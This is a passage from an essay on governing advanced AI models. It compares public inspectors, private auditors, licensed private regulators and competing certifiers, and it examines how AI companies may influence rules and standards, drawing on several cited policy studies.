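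The Institute is publicly funded, so it does not depend on companies for money, but like METR it needs their goodwill for access. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues cite the delay to Britain's AI bill as one sign that governments are weakening regulation. The delay could also have an innocent cause, such as uncertainty about what the law should require.

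| Place | Main lines of division | What public bodies can obtain | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Models or products; who made them; type of product; country | Any model access the evaluation needs, and product logs once those rules start | Fines; keeping a model off the market |
| California (SB 53) | Company size; state | Safety plans, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Civil penalties |
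| New York (RAISE Act) | Company size; state | Safety plans and incident reports | Civil penalties |
| US federal government | Federal or state | Model access by agreement | None specific to advanced models |
| UK | Advanced models or products; sector | Model access by agreement | Existing powers over products |

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers legal thresholds based on companies to those based on models. He notes that older thresholds missed some of the first "reasoning" models, which were among the most advanced. A company-based rule also covers internal models and changes to old ones. However, a small company with a dangerous model may fall below the revenue threshold.

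### Public inspectors and private testers

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) come closest to proposing a division by method in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need white-box (full) or grey-box (partial) access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could do much of the black-box testing and check companies' security and management. They argue that public bodies are most needed where the possible harm is large and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to check.

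Stein and colleagues reached this view by studying nine auditing systems, most of them American, in high-risk industries. They ranked the industries by those dangers and difficulties, and by how involved public bodies were. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the dangers and difficulties were greater. In aviation, public bodies help to design audits, collect evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while public bodies judge the auditors. In cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, the plants' own staff help to collect evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

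This evidence shows what governments have done but not how well it worked, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how effective the nine systems were. They assumed that an auditing system works well when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry, which is close to assuming what a study of effectiveness would have to test.

The most serious problem with their proposal is that it could separate findings that make sense only together. In the auditing experiments, an investigator sometimes used the output of an interpretability tool to decide what to ask the model. If a public body had the tool and a private firm asked the questions, they would need permission to talk to each other and a reason to do so. The method used is also a poor guide to how much secrecy an audit needs. A tester who asks a model for help with a biological weapon may need only black-box access, but the questions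 and answers could be more dangerous than most of what an interpretability researcher sees.

Stein and colleagues' three steps offer a way around this. A public body can judge evidence that it didn't collect, as happens at the nuclear plants. If private testers had to send their full results to a public body, that body could combine them with its own work on the model's internals and act as a lead auditor with legal powers. The proposal's wording also allows public bodies to run the most dangerous black-box tests.

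Public bodies would need enough skilled staff. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that large jurisdictions such as the EU or the United States may need hundreds. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel notes that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more. Staff borrowed from companies bring expertise, but they may expect to return to those companies.

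### Teams of auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise or can move fast enough. An organisation that lacks some of the skills for an audit could hire subcontractors or form a consortium with others.

Auditing in a team can weaken accountability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missing a serious fault costs an auditor 90 in fines and lost business, and that an extra check costs 20 and reduces the chance of missing the fault by 50 percentage points. The check is worth 45 to an auditor working alone, which is more than it costs. If three firms share the loss equally, it is worth only 15 to each, and none will pay for it alone. They could agree to split the cost, but only if all three know that the check is needed, and if they are specialists, they may not all know.

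Making each firm liable for the whole loss would restore the incentive but might drive away small non-profits that couldn't pay. Alternatively, a lead auditor could accept liability for the whole loss and refuse to sign until the specialists have done their work, but it would have to understand that work well enough to know when to refuse.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, whose inspections seem to have improved company audits. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval. The worry is that anyone who influenced this one body would influence every auditor. If it approved a weak test that AI companies liked, auditors could use that test and still follow the rules.

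However, without such a body, each company could reward whichever auditor had the weakest standards. Brundage and colleagues would limit companies' influence with standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors. They also want auditors to choose their own measures rather than only confirm results on measures the company picked. These safeguards seem sensible, though several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would gain business from compulsory audits.

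### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could write detailed rules, monitor compliance and impose penalties. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

Hadfield and Clark see two problems with present arrangements. First, legislatures cannot turn general aims into technical rules fast enough, so they leave the details to standards bodies where industry has great influence. Second, those details often involve political choices that elected governments ought to make, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, governments would make these choices, and competition would encourage private regulators to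 invent better ways of carrying them out.

One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, much as Countrywide moved to OTS. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would judge regulators by results and revoke the licences of those that failed. This could work for their examples of fraudulent payments and self-driving car accidents, which happen often enough for the government to count them.

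Judging regulators by their results would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator and a lenient one have ten clients each, and the chance of a disaster each year is 1 per cent for each of the strict regulator's clients and 2 per cent for each of the lenient regulator's. After five years, the strict regulator has a 61 per cent chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 36 per cent chance. A government that waited for results would often be unable to tell them apart until a disaster had happened. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise that regulatory markets were meant to find outside government. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation.

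Under Ball's voluntary plan, a developer could ask a private body authorised by the government to certify that the developer met a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing their models. Ball wants several certifiers to compete because he thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and suffer from political problems.

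Several competing certifiers are a weaker safeguard than several overseers who must all approve, because a developer needs to satisfy only one certifier. Suppose three certifiers each independently catch 60 per cent of careless developers. If all three had to approve, a careless developer would pass about 6 per cent of the time. If it needed only one certificate and could apply to each certifier in turn, it would pass about 78 per cent of the time. Banning new applications after a refusal would lower this to 40 per cent, if the developer didn't know which certifier was easiest. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to work even though developers choose their certifiers.

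Ball's plan also weakens oversight by the courts, which a developer can't choose. An injured person can sue without the company's permission, and a court can make the company hand over internal documents. Ball would reply that lawsuits are too slow and uncertain to govern AI during a rapid transition, whereas a certifier can act before anyone is hurt. That is a fair argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but a weaker one for giving some of them up. However, developers might not volunteer for certification without something valuable in return.

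### How companies influence the rules

Companies can also influence the rules before any auditor starts work. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February of that year. Thirteen were Americans from government, research and civil society, three were at European organisations and one was British. Nobody they approached worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most and whether any were missing.

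| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which problems and solutions people discuss) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status, such as deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

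Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any law, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before the EU, Britain or the United States was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they provide little evidence about the capture of inspectors.

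Later research has described capture in more detail but has not measured how much of it occurs. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common included shaping public debate and evading or disputing existing laws. The researchers call the situation an emergency but say that their study does not measure how widespread capture is. News reports are a poor guide to this anyway, because journalists look for misconduct and can't report private influence they never discover.

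Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, business comments should have contained more of it than others. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control officials' information.

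The study counted only the sources that people cited in public, so it could not detect private meetings or facts that companies kept to themselves. It also measured what officials received rather than what they believed. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses and other well-resourced groups had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company whose executives can make their case to officials in private may not need to cite many sources.

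### Channels that reach every body

Dividing tasks would be most effective against influence that a company has to exert on one body at a time, such as the promise of another contract, the threat of withdrawing access or a long friendship with an inspector. If a company paid or befriended the testers, those reading the logs could still report a fault, provided they were able to find the same one.

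Capture through the hope of a job in industry is harder to prevent. Testers, interpretability researchers and log analysts may belong to different bodies but want to work for the same few companies. Several experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected more people to move between government and industry once AI rules came into force. A waiting period before taking an industry job would have to apply at all the bodies, or people could avoid it by moving first to a body without one and then to a company.

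A company can also use information management on every body at once, by sending them all the same misleading description of a model. Three inexperienced bodies would probably turn to the same dominant companies for expertise, as *Law Proofing the Future* describes policymakers doing, and might even meet the same people.

Shared standards are the most worrying channel for company influence, because companies that shape a standard don't have to influence each auditor directly. Suppose they persuade a standards body that a model is safe if it refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests in a chat window. Testers will count refusals, interpretability researchers will study how the model refuses, and log readers will search for refusals that failed. All three may do their work honestly and still approve a model that causes harm when it works for hours as an agent.

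Something like this may already have happened in Europe. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Birhane and colleagues, industry helped draft the code, and the text became weaker at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. Companies had legitimate reasons to take part, since they know which requirements are practical, and the weakening doesn't prove that they caused it. But a weakness in the code could affect the AI Office, its outside experts and any auditor who uses the code as a checklist.

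Companies can gain influence more slowly through research funding. Academics who study large models often need companies' computing power, so companies can influence which auditing tools exist and what future auditors learn. Companies can also influence all the auditing bodies by lobbying the legislature that divided the work, because it can cut their budgets or take away their right to see models.

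Each body could partly protect itself against a captured standard by setting aside some time for its own tests, which neither the company nor the standards body has approved. Companies would complain, with some justification, that they could not know in advance what would count as safe, and results from different bodies would be harder to compare. The tests would also be of little use unless the law let a body act on a serious danger that the standard had left out.
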